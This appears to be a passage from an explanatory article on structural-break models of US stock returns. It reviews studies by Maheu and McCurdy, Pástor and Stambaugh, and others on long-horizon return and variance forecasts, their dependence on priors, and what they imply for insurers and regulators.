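False alarms were common when the submodels used a single normal distribution. In August 1893, that version put the probability of a break earlier that year at 91%, but by 1903 that probability had fallen below 10%. With a mixture of two normals, the probability reached 45% in January 1894 and dropped to 12% a month later, because the mixture can account for a few extreme months without a break.

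The method used nearly all the data until about 1930, but in January 1960 it used about 21 years of history on average. Maheu and McCurdy conclude that a fixed ten-year window was never the best choice.

They then tested forecasts of cumulative returns made from September 1943 onwards. The table shows how much allowing for breaks reduced the root mean squared error.

| Horizon | Forecast of the return | Forecast of the variance |
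|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1% | 6% |
| 1 year | 0.7% | 18% |
| 10 years | 2.1% | 20% |
| 20 years | 3.3% | 16% |

At twenty years, the typical error in the return fell only from 99 points to 96, and the test period contains just three separate twenty-year periods. The gains for variance are more convincing, but Maheu and McCurdy calculate long-run variance by adding up the variances of the individual months. This leaves out the covariances between months that arise because they share an unknown mean, and those covariances cause nearly all the extra risk in the example above. Their test therefore supports using breaks to forecast volatility but provides little evidence about the spread of thirty-year outcomes.

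### The equity premium since 1834

Pástor and Stambaugh (2000), in *The Equity Premium and Structural Breaks*, looked for breaks in the equity premium, which they estimated from 1,982 months of US returns beginning in 1834. Their change-point model has 16 stable regimes, separated by 15 short transitions.

The mean return of a regime that lasts a decade or so is hard to estimate from returns alone, so Pástor and Stambaugh add economic assumptions as priors. They assume that the premium is positive, that large shifts in it are unlikely, and that it tends to be higher in more volatile regimes. They also assume that share prices usually rise when the premium falls, because investors then discount future dividends at a lower rate.

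With these assumptions, the estimated premium stays between about 4% and 6% a year. It rises through much of the nineteenth century, peaks in the 1930s and then mostly declines, with its sharpest fall in the 1990s. Without the assumption about prices, the estimated premium rises in the 1990s instead. The high returns of that decade may reflect a higher average return, or a one-off gain as investors came to accept a lower average return. A thirty-year forecast made in 2000 would have depended heavily on which explanation the forecaster chose.

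Prices move in the opposite direction to the premium, which also changes the effect of a break. In the central case of their prior, a one-point fall in the yearly premium adds about 15 points to returns over a one-year transition. If the premium fell by two points at the start of a thirty-year forecast, the investor would gain about 30 points early on and lose 60 over the full period. Over ten years the loss would be only 20 points, less than the gain. For an insurer with a ten-year guarantee, the dangerous break would therefore be a rise in the premium, because prices would fall at once and the higher returns would make up the loss only slowly. This offset applies when investors change the return they require, but a fall in expected profits brings no such gain.

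### Risk for long-term investors

*Are Stocks Really Less Volatile in the Long Run?*, by Pástor and Stambaugh, concludes that for an investor who has to forecast, the variance of share returns is higher per year over long periods than over short ones. An early version estimated that thirty-year variance was 21% to 75% higher per year than one-year variance. Many investors believe instead that shares become safer over long periods. Pástor and Stambaugh cite estimates by Jeremy Siegel, based on two centuries of US data, in which variance per year is much lower over several decades than over short periods.

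In their model, expected returns change gradually rather than in sudden breaks, and investors can observe them only through imperfect predictors. Low returns tend to be followed by higher expected ones, which reduces long-run risk, but uncertainty about future expected returns outweighs that reduction. In the example with breaks, thirty-year variance is 61% higher per year than one-year variance, within the same range. Any lasting, poorly observed change in the mean therefore seems to add this risk, whether sudden or gradual.

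The conclusion depends on the prior. Later research found that shares become less volatile over long horizons if the model doesn't allow a negative expected premium. This restriction rules out many of the poor long-run outcomes and makes the other parameters easier to estimate.

Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2010) found that possible future breaks are an important risk for long-term buy-and-hold investors, and can make it best to hold fewer shares as the horizon lengthens. Ang and Timmermann cite their work as an application of the change-point model to share returns. A common approximation sets the fraction of wealth held in shares to the expected premium divided by the product of risk aversion and yearly variance. With a premium of 5%, a risk aversion of 5 and the breaks in the example, this gives 43% for one year and 27% for thirty, compared with 44% at every horizon without breaks.

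In the example, after a century of data, an investor who ignores breaks and treats the mean as constant revises the estimate by only 1% of each year's surprise instead of 3%. Qiu tested the consequences of such slow learning using factor portfolios, which buy shares with a certain trait and sell shares without it.

In two standard sets of factors, returns and Sharpe ratios were higher over long horizons after periods when a model with breaks explained returns much better than a stable one, and there was no sudden collapse. Qiu interprets this as a reward for bearing uncertainty about the model. In a wider set of trading strategies, such periods were more strongly associated with later drawdowns and downside volatility. Neglecting breaks therefore seems to have no single effect on later returns. These results also concern differences between shares, while an insurer's guarantee usually depends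 on the whole market.

### Where the assumptions come from

The main objection to these models is that the size and frequency of future breaks come largely from the prior. In Maheu and McCurdy's method, the weight on forecasts based on past data is multiplied by 1 − λ each year, where λ is the yearly chance of a break, and the rest of the weight goes to the prior. Their final estimate of λ is 0.106, which gives the data a weight of 33% in the forecast for year ten and 3.5% for year thirty. Over the whole thirty years, the prior has about 73% of the weight in the expected return.

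Their last estimate of the premium, 3.8% a year, is also much closer to their prior mean (3.7%) than to the historical average (5.2%). They still found strong evidence of past breaks with wider priors, but this does not make the long-horizon forecast robust, because a change in the prior mean would carry over almost directly to the forecasts for later years.

Pesaran and colleagues reduce this dependence by estimating the common distribution from past regimes. But they had only seven regimes to work with, and they had to choose one prior carefully. If that prior put too much weight on small differences between regimes, the estimated coefficients clustered around their average regardless of the data.

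Past regimes contain even less information about average share returns. With a break every 15 years, each regime's average return has a standard error of 3.9 points, more than the 3-point spread in the true means. Even an analyst who knew every break date would need about 23 regimes, or 350 years of data, to show at two standard errors that the averages varied more than chance would explain.

The choice has a large effect. The table gives the standard deviation of the thirty-year log return under different assumptions, with today's mean treated as known and equal to the average. Without breaks, the standard deviation is 82 points.

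| Standard deviation of new means | A break every 50 years | Every 15 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 84 | 86 | 85 |
| 3 points | 90 | 95 | 92 |
| 6 points | 109 | 126 | 117 |

The size of breaks matters far more than their frequency. Frequent breaks are almost certain to occur within the thirty years, while rare ones may not, but when breaks are frequent, each new mean lasts for less time and their effects partly cancel. An analyst who can defend only one assumption should therefore focus on how far the mean could move.

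Defenders of these models reply that a model without breaks also has a prior, which sets the probability of a break at zero. The data do not support that choice any better. With breaks of the size in the main example, the correlation between one year's return and the next is 0.036, while the standard error of an estimate from 44 years of data is 0.15. Returns from a market with such breaks would therefore usually look like returns from a market without them.

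This is a good reply to anyone who rejects breaks as mere assumption, because it leaves no neutral option, but it does not show which assumption is right. It also gives companies more room to choose a convenient assumption. An insurer could adopt a break model, assume small breaks and report nearly the same capital as before. A regulator could prevent this by prescribing the spread of new means, much as US regulators already prescribe the average share return.

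Evidence from outside the series can narrow the choice. *Break Risk* uses many individual shares to detect breaks faster, and economic priors to rule out implausible values after a break. Many shares can quickly reveal a change in how returns respond to a predictor such as the dividend yield, but they help less with the market's average return, because market-wide shocks affect them all. Other countries' histories offer more varied regimes, though the analyst must judge which could occur in the home country.

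Some regimes leave no returns to estimate from. Maheu and McCurdy's data have a four-month gap in 1914, when the New York Stock Exchange closed at the start of the First World War. Russian shareholders lost everything after the revolution of 1917. A common distribution fitted to American returns gives a total loss almost no probability, however many new regimes the model allows.
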